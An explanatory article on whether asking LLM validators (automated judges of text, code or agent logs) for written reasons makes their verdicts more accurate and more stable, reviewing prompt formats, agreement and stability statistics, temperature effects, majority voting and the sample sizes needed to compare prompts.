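# Does asking an LLM validator for its reasons make its verdicts more accurate and more stable?

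## What an LLM validator does, and the ways of asking it for reasons

An LLM validator is a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, used to judge a piece of work. It may judge an exam answer, a summary, a computer program or another model's reply to a user. Its verdict can be as short as the word "incorrect". Papers also call it a judge, grader, autograder, verifier or critic. A developer can have the validator return the verdict alone (a direct verdict) or write out its reasons as well. Writing reasons takes more time and money, because the model must generate a paragraph or several pages instead of a single word. Developers often ask for reasons anyway, hoping for better verdicts, and since 2022 researchers have tested in several ways whether they get them.

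In a survey of AI agents, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use "validator" more broadly, for any outside check on a model's output. One example is a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. A failed test shows that something is wrong but not what caused it. A language model can judge work that nobody knows how to test this way, such as an essay, and can state reasons for its verdict.

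### Where developers use validators

LLM validators are best known for scoring benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models. When the tasks are open-ended, no simple program can mark the answers, and human raters are slow and expensive. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-part questions, in categories from roleplay to mathematics, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge the replies of six chatbots. They also collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of votes, while the raters agreed with one another on 81%. Because of results like these, many researchers came to believe that a model could replace human raters.

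Validators also choose among candidate answers. In a procedure called best-of-N, a model answers the same question several times and the validator picks the answer to keep. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns that scores that look good overall can still lead to bad picks.

Verdicts can serve as rewards in training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, had a model compare two replies to each of 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful content, and pick the less harmful reply according to a written principle. Those picks helped train a second model, whose scores served as the reward for a chatbot. Errors matter more here than on a benchmark, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever the validator favours. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) raised this concern because its GPT-4 validator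 gave summaries by the older model GPT-3.5 higher average scores than human-written ones, even on articles where human judges had preferred the human summary.

A newer job for validators is checking the work of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had models grade the logs of agents that were trying to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software interface. Such logs can contain tens of thousands of words and word fragments. The team also used a validator to filter artificial data. One model wrote an answer meant to deserve a particular score, a second model scored it and justified its score, and the team discarded the answer if the two scores differed.

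### Pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two

Verdicts come in three common formats, and an arithmetic problem from Zheng and colleagues shows how they differ. Benjamin buys five science fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, for a total of $280. Two chatbots answered wrongly, one with $115 and the other with $295.

| Format | What the validator receives | A right verdict |
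|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The question and the answer $295 | Incorrect |
| Score | The question, the answer $295 and a scale from 1 to 10 | A low score; how low depends on the criteria |
| Choice between two | The question and both answers | A tie, if the format allows one |

The option to declare a tie matters. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the choice between two as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns one of the responses. Under that definition, the validator must choose one of Benjamin's totals even though both are wrong, so a developer can't tell from the result whether either answer is correct.

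Scores raise a different difficulty, because a number such as 4 has no fixed meaning. Developers therefore supply a rubric, a set of written criteria for each score or verdict. A rubric for the bookstore problem might give two points for each correct subtotal and four for the correct total, so an answer of only "$295" would earn nothing. Rubrics can be blunt. One example in Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a guide for developers, counts an answer as incorrect if its first sentence doesn't name a certain company.

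Developers can also supply a reference answer, a known good answer to compare the output with ($280 in this example). Anthropic calls this a "golden answer" in its collection of worked examples for developers. Sometimes the output must match it exactly, and sometimes it only gives the grader a point of comparison. The validators in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) score a student's solution using both a rubric and a reference answer, so partial credit and missing steps matter as well as the final number.

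Scoring many answers takes fewer verdicts than comparing every pair. Ten answers need 10 scores but 45 comparisons, because N answers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. But Zheng and colleagues expected scores to miss small differences between answers, and to change more than pairwise choices when a developer replaces one validator model with another.

### What "asking for reasons" can mean

Many validators give no reasons. The scoring prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* instructs the model to give a single whole number from 0 to 100 "with no explanation". *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for validators, includes a judge that only names the response it prefers.

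In a reasons-first format, the validator writes its reasons before its verdict. The standard prompts of Zheng and colleagues ask the model for a short explanation, followed by a letter or a rating in double brackets. In their version for mathematics, the model first solves the problem itself and then compares both answers with its own. *JudgeBench* also tests a judge that writes its own reference answer before it analyses the two responses. The quality of that reference answer depends on the ability of the model that wrote it.

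A verdict-first format asks for the verdict before the reasons. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) uses a prompt that asks for two scores on the first line and a full explanation on the next. The finished output looks much the same to a reader in either format, but the two formats work quite differently for the model because of how it produces text.

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. If x is the prompt together with the item being judged, r is the reasons and v is the verdict, then in a reasons-first format the verdict comes from p(v | x, r), the probability of each verdict given the prompt, the item and the reasons already written. In a verdict-first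 format, the verdict comes from p(v | x) and the reasons then come from p(r | x, v), so the reasons can depend on the verdict but can't influence it.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, point out that if the model were stopped right after the rating, its output would have the same form as a direct verdict. They add that the request for an explanation can still change the verdict because it is part of the input x, even though the explanation itself, written after the rating, cannot. They guess that a model that has to explain its rating leans towards ratings that are easy to explain.

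The bookstore problem shows that a reasons-first prompt does not guarantee reasoning before judgement. Zheng and colleagues used their standard prompt, which asks for the explanation before the verdict. GPT-4 began its explanation by declaring that $295 was correct, before doing any arithmetic. It then calculated the subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but wrongly added them up to $295 and chose that answer. Given the question alone, GPT-4 answered $280, which is the correct total.

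Some developers ask for a structured check instead of free prose. Dev and colleagues tested a method that gives the model one required element of a good answer at a time. The model returns 1 if the element is present and 0 if not, and a program adds up the results. For Benjamin's books, there could be four checks, one for each subtotal and one for the total. They also tested a method that breaks a broad rubric into a tree of smaller, weighted criteria. A structured check shows where a score came from, though the validator may not explain it in prose.

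Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they reason at length before answering. The order is the same as in a reasons-first format, but the model does this because of its training, so the prompt need not mention reasons. For example, the scoring prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) requests only a whole number from 0 to 9, but a reasoning model can still work through the item before it writes the number. A reply that looks like a direct verdict, or like a verdict followed by an explanation, may therefore come after pages of reasoning that the user never sees.

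The last practice is to train the validator on examples that contain written reasons, taken from people or from a stronger model. Bai and colleagues suggested, as future work, training models to imitate the explanations people give when they evaluate AI behaviour. A validator trained on reasons does not necessarily write out its own. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that train a smaller model on a stronger one's reasoning so that the smaller model no longer has to write out its reflections when in use.

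### How written reasons became a common default

Asking a validator for its reasons grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, a technique in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Bai and colleagues applied it to validation in December 2022. In the basic version of their method, the model compared two replies, labeled (A) and (B), and the researchers read off the probability it gave to each. These probabilities are the verdict distribution, from which the software then picks a verdict. In the other version, the model first continued from the words "Let's think step-by-step". The paper reported that this led larger models to make better choices. However, the written reasoning usually named the preferred option before the model gave its verdict, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, far more confident than the model's accuracy justified. The researchers therefore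 limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60% before using them in training.

In G-Eval, from March 2023, the model uses the task and the criteria to write a list of evaluation steps, such as reading the article and then checking that the summary covers its main points. It does this once, before it sees any summary, and then fills in a form marked "scores ONLY" for each summary. The steps work as a longer rubric. The paper uses the term chain of thought, and readers often cite it as another early case of a validator that reasons, but the model gives no reasons for individual items. G-Eval also uses the verdict distribution, multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up the results. If the model gives a 60% probability to a 3 and 40% to a 4, the final score is 3.4.

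MT-Bench, a question set that Zheng and colleagues published in June 2023, probably did the most to spread the reasons-first format, because its prompts were public and easy to copy. Zheng and colleagues also valued explanations for their usefulness to human readers. When a human rater disagreed with GPT-4, they showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Later that year, Chiang and Lee advised developers to always have the model explain or analyse when it rates.

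Anthropic still tells developers to have the model think before it decides on a score and then to discard the reasoning. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supplies a ready-made validator prompt that puts the explanation before the answer, and the scoring template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise puts the reasoning before the score. But research results since 2023 are mixed, so putting the reasoning first has less support than its popularity suggests.

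### Accuracy and stability

People who say that reasons make a validator "better" may mean that it becomes more accurate or more stable. Accuracy is how often its verdicts match a trusted answer or, where only human ratings exist, how well they agree with those ratings. Stability is how consistently it gives the same verdict when it judges the same item again, or judges it after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of two answers.

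Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan. When answer A came first, GPT-4 preferred A as more detailed and pointed to its advice on dress and language. When B came first, it preferred B as more detailed and pointed to its advice on titles and eye contact. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so someone who read only one would not notice that the verdict was unstable.

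A more stable validator is not necessarily more accurate. When the same researchers added three examples of good judgements to the prompt, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. They were right not to call this an improvement in accuracy, because a validator that makes the same mistake about Benjamin's books on every run is perfectly stable on that item but always wrong. A less stable validator can also be more accurate. One that reaches the right verdict on four runs out of five, whatever the item, is right more often than one that never changes its verdict but is wrong about half the items.

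Asking for written reasons could make verdicts more accurate but less stable. A model that works through a problem may catch an error it would have missed in giving a direct verdict. But the reasoning is long and can differ each time, and one different step early on may lead to a different verdict. Dev and colleagues left reasoning models out of their comparison of graders partly because of this variation. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and many reasoning models do not let the user set it to zero.

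## How accuracy and stability are measured, and how much data a comparison needs

When a developer adds a request for reasons to a validator's prompt and the validator's score on a test set rises from 80% to 82%, the reasons may have helped, or the gain may be due to chance. To find out which, the developer has to measure accuracy and stability separately and, for a gain this small, test about two thousand items.

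### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the trusted answer. It can make a poor validator look good when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90 out of 100 exam answers are correct, a validator that passes every answer is right 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 mistakes.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. Let p_o be the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict. Then

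κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The validator that passes everything agrees with the answer key on 90% of items, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so its κ is 0.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 validators. On MT-Bench they agreed with human raters on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance can't explain most of this gap, although the paper attributes the gap to it. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, and at that level 85% agreement gives a κ of about 0.78. A more likely cause is that the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that the human raters called a tie, while κ seems to include them. A κ of 0.48 would then correspond to about 65% agreement with ties counted. Anyone comparing figures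 from two papers should first check how each one treats ties.

When a validator gives scores, researchers often report how well they correlate with human ratings. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how similarly they rank the items. A validator that gives every answer two points too many can still correlate perfectly with the right scores on both measures. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten statements. The model's totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, but it credited answers with 10.4% of the statements they did not contain and missed only 0.1% of those they did. If there is a pass mark, this leniency lets weak answers pass, and the correlation does not reveal the problem.

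### Measures of stability

The flip rate is the share of items on which two runs of the same validator disagree. If a validator has probability p of giving the right verdict on a pass-or-fail item, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because either run can be the right one. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, use this formula for AI agents that make clinical decisions. They estimate the rate by running each case several times and counting the pairs that disagree. If three runs out of ten return "incorrect" and seven return "correct", 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47%.

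| Chance of a right verdict on one run | Chance that two runs disagree | Chance that a majority of five runs is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 48% | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 48% | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.01 |

If a new prompt lowers the chance of a correct verdict on an item from 0.4 to 0.1, two runs disagree 18% of the time instead of 48%, so the validator has become more stable but less accurate. The flip rate would also be 18% if the chance of a correct verdict were 0.9, so it can't be used on its own to tell whether the validator is usually right or usually wrong.

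A flip rate also means little without knowing how varied the verdicts are. Krippendorff's alpha takes this into account:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Here D_o is the disagreement between runs on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement between verdicts drawn at random from the whole set. If half the verdicts are "pass", random pairs disagree 50% of the time, and a flip rate of 5% gives an α of 0.90. If 90% of the verdicts are "pass", random pairs disagree only 18% of the time, and the same flip rate gives an α of 0.72. Alpha works for any number of runs, and for scores it can count large gaps more heavily than small ones. By convention, an α above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good.

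When a validator chooses between two answers, researchers also swap their order and count how often the preferred answer changes. Norman and colleagues call this the position flip rate. It includes random flips as well as any caused by the order, so they also report position bias, which is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. A validator that chose at random would have a high position flip rate and no position bias.

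Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE around this idea. For each of 650 questions, a validator compares six answers in all 15 possible pairs, judging each pair in both orders. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the two orders give inconsistent verdicts. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. For example, if a validator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders, no ranking fits all six verdicts, and two of them have to change.

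The two measures overlap heavily. Every pair with inconsistent verdicts needs at least one change, so the violation score can't be lower than the number of such pairs. On SAGE's harder set, where one model wrote all six answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an instability of 0.250, or 3.75 pairs out of 15, and a violation score of 4.08. Nearly all of its inconsistency therefore came from individual pairs, and very little from circular preferences. Human raters had an instability of 0.332 on that set, but Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of a pair to different people, so this figure measures disagreement between people and is little evidence of how consistent each person is.

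Neither SAGE measure checks verdicts against correct answers. This makes both inexpensive to use, but a validator that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score on each. Across 13 models, the measures tracked error rates closely, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. Stronger models tend to be both more stable and more accurate, which is enough to produce such correlations. The correlations don't show that switching to a prompt that makes a given model more stable also makes it more accurate. Showing that would require measuring accuracy directly under each prompt, including for the self-written rubrics that reduced inconsistency in SAGE.

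### Temperature, and why a repeatable verdict can be unreliable

At temperature T, the software in effect raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a validator that gives direct verdicts assigns 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B. At temperature 1 it picks A 60% of the time, and two runs disagree 48% of the time (the flip rate). At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100% and the flip rate approaches zero.

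Setting the temperature to zero makes a validator's verdict repeatable without strengthening its preference. A validator with a 51% preference repeats its verdict as consistently as one with a 99% preference, although a small change in the prompt's wording could easily reverse the weaker one. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) call this "fixed randomness". A fixed random seed, which makes the software repeat the same random choices, has a similar effect. The developer sees one draw repeatedly and may mistake it for a strong preference.

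Schroeder and Wood-Doughty measured variation by having several models pick the best of five responses 100 times per question. The printed template asks for the letter of the best response and then an explanation, although the paper describes the prompt as chain-of-thought. At a temperature of 0.25, agreement among three validators ranged from 17% to 100% across the 100 repetitions.

In a reasons-first format, temperature zero also hides the variation in the reasons. Other lines of reasoning that were almost as probable may lead to the opposite verdict, and a developer who only uses temperature zero will never see them.

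Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee repeatability. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as a validator at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and the validator's scores still varied. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw no variation at temperature zero in three of the four models they ran on their own machines, but a model they reached over the internet still gave different results on repeated runs. Companies that host models process many users' requests together, and the way requests are grouped can slightly change the arithmetic.

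### How much validators fluctuate in practice

Three studies from 2026 give a sense of the size of these effects, though none of them set out to test written reasons.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks, at temperature 1. The main prompt asked for "exactly one label", so the models gave direct verdicts. On average, 13.6% of runs departed from the most common verdict on the task. Yagubyan calls this a flip rate, but two runs disagree with each other more often than one run departs from the majority. For example, if 20% of runs depart from the majority, two runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The same formula, 2p(1 − p), applied to the paper's results for each task, gives a two-run flip rate of at least 18% for both models.

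Most of the instability came from 15 tasks, where 23.6% of runs departed from the majority, compared with 2.9% on the other 14. Both answers to each task were good, which made the choices harder than in many real uses. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so part of the instability may come from position. At temperature zero, the average share of runs departing from the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining instability to small variations in how OpenAI's servers run the models. Position could also contribute if the order still varied.

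On ten of the tasks, Yagubyan also tried a prompt that told the models to "think step by step" before giving a verdict. The verdicts were generally less stable than with the main prompt, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. This is weak evidence against asking for reasons, because the two prompts also differed in other wording, and the models may not have written any steps, since the second prompt still asked them to output exactly one verdict.

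Yagubyan then calculated how many runs a developer needs for a stable majority verdict. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs were needed for 90% agreement and eleven for 95%. For the 15 unstable tasks, 90% agreement took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough for 95%. These reliability curves measure only stability, because Yagubyan compares the validator with its own majority verdict. Yagubyan nevertheless calls departures from the majority "incorrect outcomes", which would be right only if the majority were always correct.

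Dalerci and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score 200 items per task, ten times each. They report scores for this test but do not mention written reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% confidence intervals for the average score were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on what the validator was scoring. These intervals are narrow, but their width is similar to the typical gap between neighbouring models in the benchmark's ranking. Single items varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 across the ten calls. When three models from different companies scored the same 200 items, their scores differed two to four times as much as GPT-4o mini's did from call to call. GPT-4o mini was the strictest of the three on 90% of items when judging whether an answer stayed faithful to its source.

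Norman and colleagues ran 17 of their 21 validators three to five times per item at temperature zero. The average alpha across runs was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, which has harder items with objectively correct answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. It's not clear how much these validators wrote before deciding. The researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most of the models that had it. They describe the outputs as short verdicts, but also list "free-form reasoning" among the data they stored.

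The most repeatable validator in that study was one of the least accurate. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had an alpha of 0.992 on MT-Bench and 0.979 on JudgeBench, the highest of the 17 validators on both benchmarks. But on JudgeBench it changed 37% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed, and its κ against the correct answers was only 0.29. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable on JudgeBench, with an alpha of 0.974, but far more accurate, with a κ of 0.88.

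### Statistics that describe the test set instead of the validator

Some researchers have borrowed reliability statistics from classical test theory, the mathematics that psychologists developed for exams. Several of these statistics are attractive because they require only one run and no known correct answers. Zhu shows that three of them can mislead people who treat them as facts about a validator.

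One is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, or KR-20. It measures whether the parts of a test go together, for example whether answers that contain one statement on a checklist also tend to contain the others. For a checklist of K statements it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²),

where p_j is the share of answers credited with statement j and s² is the variance of the total scores. No term in the formula belongs to the validator. Zhu calculated it for the 180 answers on which Claude Haiku 4.5 had returned usable yes-or-no verdicts, and got 0.5223. The correct verdicts, with no errors at all, gave 0.5231. Someone who took 0.52 as the model's reliability would think poorly of it, but a perfect marker would have received the same value. In simulations with the model's error rate fixed at 4.7%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality.

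The dependability index and Livingston-Lewis accuracy cause a similar confusion for verdicts with a pass mark. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the right pass-or-fail decision on 90% to 96% of answers, depending on the pass mark. Its dependability index was 0.52 to 0.74, and even a perfect marker's was only 0.54 to 0.68, because the index depends on how far the scores lie from the pass mark. The perfect marker's Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85, because that measure treats the ten statements as a sample from a larger pool and counts chance in which statements were sampled as error.

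Zhu's remedy is to calculate any such coefficient on the correct verdicts as well, and to report the validator's rates of wrong passes and wrong fails. A developer who doesn't have the correct verdicts can still vary the wording of the prompt and measure how much the validator's verdicts change. Running one prompt many times isn't a substitute, because it only measures the randomness in how the software picks tokens.

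### What voting can and cannot fix

Many developers run a validator several times and take the majority verdict. If it is right on an item with probability 0.6, the chance that at least three of five independent runs are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If the probability is 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.32. Voting pushes each item towards the validator's most common verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. On a test set where half the items have a probability of 0.6 and half have 0.4, voting leaves accuracy at 50% but lowers the flip rate from 48% to 43%.

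A validator's overall accuracy doesn't show how accurate it is on each item. A validator with 60% accuracy may be right 60% of the time on every item, or it may always be right on 60% of the items and always wrong on the rest. In the second case, voting changes nothing. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that real validators are closer to the second case. They tested Qwen3-1.7B, another small Alibaba model, on LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which the worse answer looks appealing. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. On LLMBar, errors on the same item correlated at 0.94 or more for all the Qwen models, and at 0.66 to 0.71 for models from the company MiniMax.

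Voting does more for stability. In the clinical agents studied by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the disagreement between runs (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%). If written reasons raise the chance of a right verdict from 0.4 to 0.6 on some items, voting will magnify that gain, and equally magnify any harm. Experiments on reasons should therefore report accuracy both for single runs and after a vote.

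### How many items a comparison needs

The best way to compare a prompt that asks for reasons with one that doesn't is to use both on the same items. Give an item +1 if only the new version judges it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these numbers is the accuracy gain, g. The average of their squares is d, the share of items on which the two versions differ in correctness. The variance is therefore d − g². Put into the general formula for paired comparisons that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses, this gives the number of items needed:

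n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g².

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size g.

To detect a gain of 2 percentage points when the versions differ on 10% of items, the developer needs about 1,950 items. Of these, the developer can expect about 117 that only the new version gets right and 78 that only the old version gets right. For a gain of 10 points with differences on 20% of items, about 150 items are enough. The gain is squared in the formula's denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

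*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that items both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't show which version is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for comparing two versions on the same items, uses only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. It checks whether those items split between the versions more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. The test can therefore detect a smaller gain in accuracy when the versions seldom differ than when they often do.

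Testing each version on a separate set of items takes many more items than testing both on the same set. At about 80% accuracy, detecting a 2-point gain would then take roughly 6,300 items per version. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired formula needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the unpaired one. Common software can also lead users to test too few items. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30 between the versions, the right number is 1,028 items, but three of the five calculation methods Kotawala checked gave 515 when the user applied a popular shortcut.

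The version of JudgeBench that Norman and colleagues used has 350 items. If two prompts give different verdicts on 20% of them, the smallest accuracy gain with an 80% chance of being detected is about 6.6 points, so a study of that size could easily miss a real gain of 3 points. The effective sample size is even smaller when items share a source. In one of Kotawala's leaderboards, treating questions on the same subject as a cluster raised the number of unclear rankings from four to six out of nine.

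To show that asking for reasons makes no difference, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks that the whole plausible range of the gain lies within a margin chosen in advance. Failing to find a difference is not enough. For a margin of 2 points either way, when two versions differ on 10% of items, the formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives about 1,550 items, which is too few. The test has to rule out both a gain and a loss larger than the margin, and 1,550 items give an 80% chance of ruling out each one but only about a 60% chance of ruling out both. An 80% chance of ruling out both takes about 2,140 items.

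### More items or more repeats

A comparison needs more items when verdicts are unstable. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a verdict with two possible values, the expected disagreement between two conditions on an item is the average of their flip rates plus the square of the real effect. If a validator has a flip rate of 18% both with and without reasons, the two versions will differ on about 18% of items even if the reasons have no effect. Detecting a 2-point gain then takes about 3,500 items.

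Repeated runs can reduce the number of items needed. If the gain were the same on every item, about 700 items would be enough when averaging five runs per item and version, but that would still take 3,500 verdicts per version. If reasons help on some items and hurt on others, which is more realistic, new items give more information per verdict than repeats do. Repeats make sense when correct answers are much harder to get than verdicts, for example when a mathematician has to check every proof.

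Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this trade-off for models that write code. With N problems and R runs per problem, the variance of a score is

(σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N,

where σ_b² is the variation in difficulty between problems and μ_w is the average variation between runs on the same problem. More problems shrink both parts, while more runs shrink only the second. For the typical model, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%, and for the most variable one by 23%. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, which left little for repeats to average out. Validators can be noisier. In Yagubyan's study, 44.7% of the variance in scores from 1 to 10 came from differences between runs, and by the same formula unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for the average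 score by about 26%.

Comparing two versions on the same items also reduces the noise from the choice of items, because an item that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025). Adding items or repeats will not show whether a result holds for another model or temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends testing several such settings or, failing that, reporting how sensitive the result is to them.

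A study of written reasons needs at least two runs per item to measure a flip rate. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough to estimate how much of the variation came from repeats, and they advise using the rest of the budget for new problems.

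## Theory: how writing reasons can change a verdict

When a validator writes its reasons before its verdict, those reasons become part of the text from which it computes the verdict. Researchers have suggested several ways this could improve the verdict and several ways it could make it worse. None of them applies to an explanation written after the verdict, although asking for such explanations has sometimes improved verdicts too.

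### How reasons could help

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. To give a direct verdict on Benjamin's books, a validator has to do three multiplications and an addition before it writes a word. If it first writes down $100, $90 and $90, it can use these results to work out the total.

A direct verdict may also leave out information that the model already holds. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found that the direct verdicts of 50 models matched human labels on only 45.6% of LLMBar's hardest comparisons, while a small classifier that read the same models' internal activations matched 84.6%. Written reasons might bring out some of this information, but the classifier's success doesn't show that they would.

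Reasons can also make a validator apply every criterion instead of forming one overall impression. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) tested this at the job site Indeed, where GPT-4.1 mini checked AI-written text against job postings and résumés. One prompt asked a single overall question for each criterion. The other had the model list the claims in the text, check each claim against the source and combine the results. The claim-by-claim check raised accuracy on four criteria by 0.2 to 10.0 percentage points, but lowered it on two others, from 95.6% to 82.1% and from 100% to 91.4%. Qi and colleagues attribute these falls to outdated human labels, and a review confirmed 67 outdated labels.

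*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a smaller benefit in fact-checking. Some claims had evidence on both sides, so the right verdict was "conflicting", but validators often ruled them supported or refuted. When the validators had to break each claim into parts before deciding, three of four models made this mistake less often. The change corrected only about half of the mistakes, and most of the strongest model's gain came with more reports of conflict where there was none.

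Finally, a validator that writes reasons can copy the relevant sentence from a long document next to the claim, so the evidence is nearby when it reaches the verdict. This only helps if the copy is accurate, and validators sometimes invent quotations. Qi and colleagues therefore measure how much of the quoted text appears in the source, and treat a low share as a sign that the verdict is unreliable.

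### How reasons could hurt

A model can add to what it has written but can't delete it, so an early mistake may carry through to the verdict. In *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025), researchers cut models' solutions to competition mathematics problems at several points and had the model finish the solution again from each point. On some problems, most of the new endings reached the right answer even though the original solution had gone wrong near its end.

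Reasons can also introduce material that sways the verdict but isn't good evidence. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared validators that saw only an answer with validators that also saw a long piece of reasoning for it. In one test, seeing the reasoning raised the share of answers that the small model Qwen3-8B passed from 63.8% to 93.6%, and lowered its accuracy from 54.6% to 41.2%. These figures imply that only about 36% of the answers were correct, and that the validator passed about nine in ten of the wrong ones when it saw the reasoning. The validator did not write this reasoning, so the result is only indirect evidence about a validator's own reasons.

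A third danger is that the model writes reasons only to defend its first impression. GPT-4 called $295 correct before doing any arithmetic on Benjamin's books, then produced a sum to match. Such reasons don't make the verdict more accurate, and they can make a guess look well founded. Reasons written to defend a verdict should at least agree with it, but Qi and colleagues found that the steps before a wrong verdict often contradict it. In those cases the verdict can't have followed from the stated reasons. Experiments that alter the reasons can test how often verdicts do follow from them.

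### Variation within and between chains of reasons

All of these effects change either which reasons the model is likely to write or which verdict it gives after writing them. Call one complete piece of written reasoning a chain. If x is the prompt and the item, r is a chain and v is the verdict, then

P(v | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(v | x, r),

where the sum runs over every chain the model could write. The result need not equal the probability of the same verdict when the model answers directly. Reasons raise accuracy on an item when the right verdict is more probable under this sum than it is as a direct verdict.

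Stability depends on how the verdict varies. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance of the verdict has two parts:

Var(v) = E[Var(v | r)] + Var(E[v | r]).

The first term is the variation within a chain, or how much the verdict would vary if the model wrote the same reasons every time. The second is the variation between chains, or how much the average verdict differs from one chain to another. *ALARM* (2025), which describes an anomaly detection system, writes out this split for a model's reasoning. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) similarly distinguishes the uncertainty about an answer before the model reasons from the uncertainty that remains after a particular chain.

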